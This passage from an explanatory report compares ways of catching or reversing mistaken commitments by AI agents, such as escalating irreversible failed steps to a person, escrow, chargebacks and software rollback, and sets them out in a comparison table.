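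When a step fails during a job, Tomašev and colleagues would have software retry it automatically if it is reversible, and stop the job or call a person if it is important and irreversible. This uses human attention where it is most valuable, provided the software has classified the step correctly. Neither they nor Reid and colleagues measured how much loss their proposals would prevent.

### How the devices compare

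The table compares how the main devices work when agents make many commitments quickly. "Holds value first" means the money or goods haven't yet reached the other side, so nobody has to recover them. "Proof of intent" means evidence of what the principal wanted the agent to do.

| Device | Acts without anyone noticing an error? | Holds value first? | Needs proof of intent? | Does its cost grow with volume? |
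|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional approval | Yes, if silence means refusal | Yes | No | Yes, in people's time |
| Escrow | Only if the evaluator finds the condition unmet | Yes | No, only proof that the condition is true | Yes, in checks and money tied up |
| Settlement lag | Only if the two sides' records differ | Yes, but the deal already binds | No, but it gives no right to cancel | Yes, though netting reduces it |
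| Cooling-off right | No | Rarely | No | Yes, in returns and refunds |
| Cancellation for mistake | No | No | Yes, and often proof of what the other side knew | Yes, because people argue most cases separately |
| Chargeback | No | No | Only in disputes over what the agent was allowed to buy | Yes, in fees and staff time |
| Software rollback | Only if a program detects the failure | No, but a snapshot keeps a copy of the earlier state | No | Slowly for files, faster for outside bookings |
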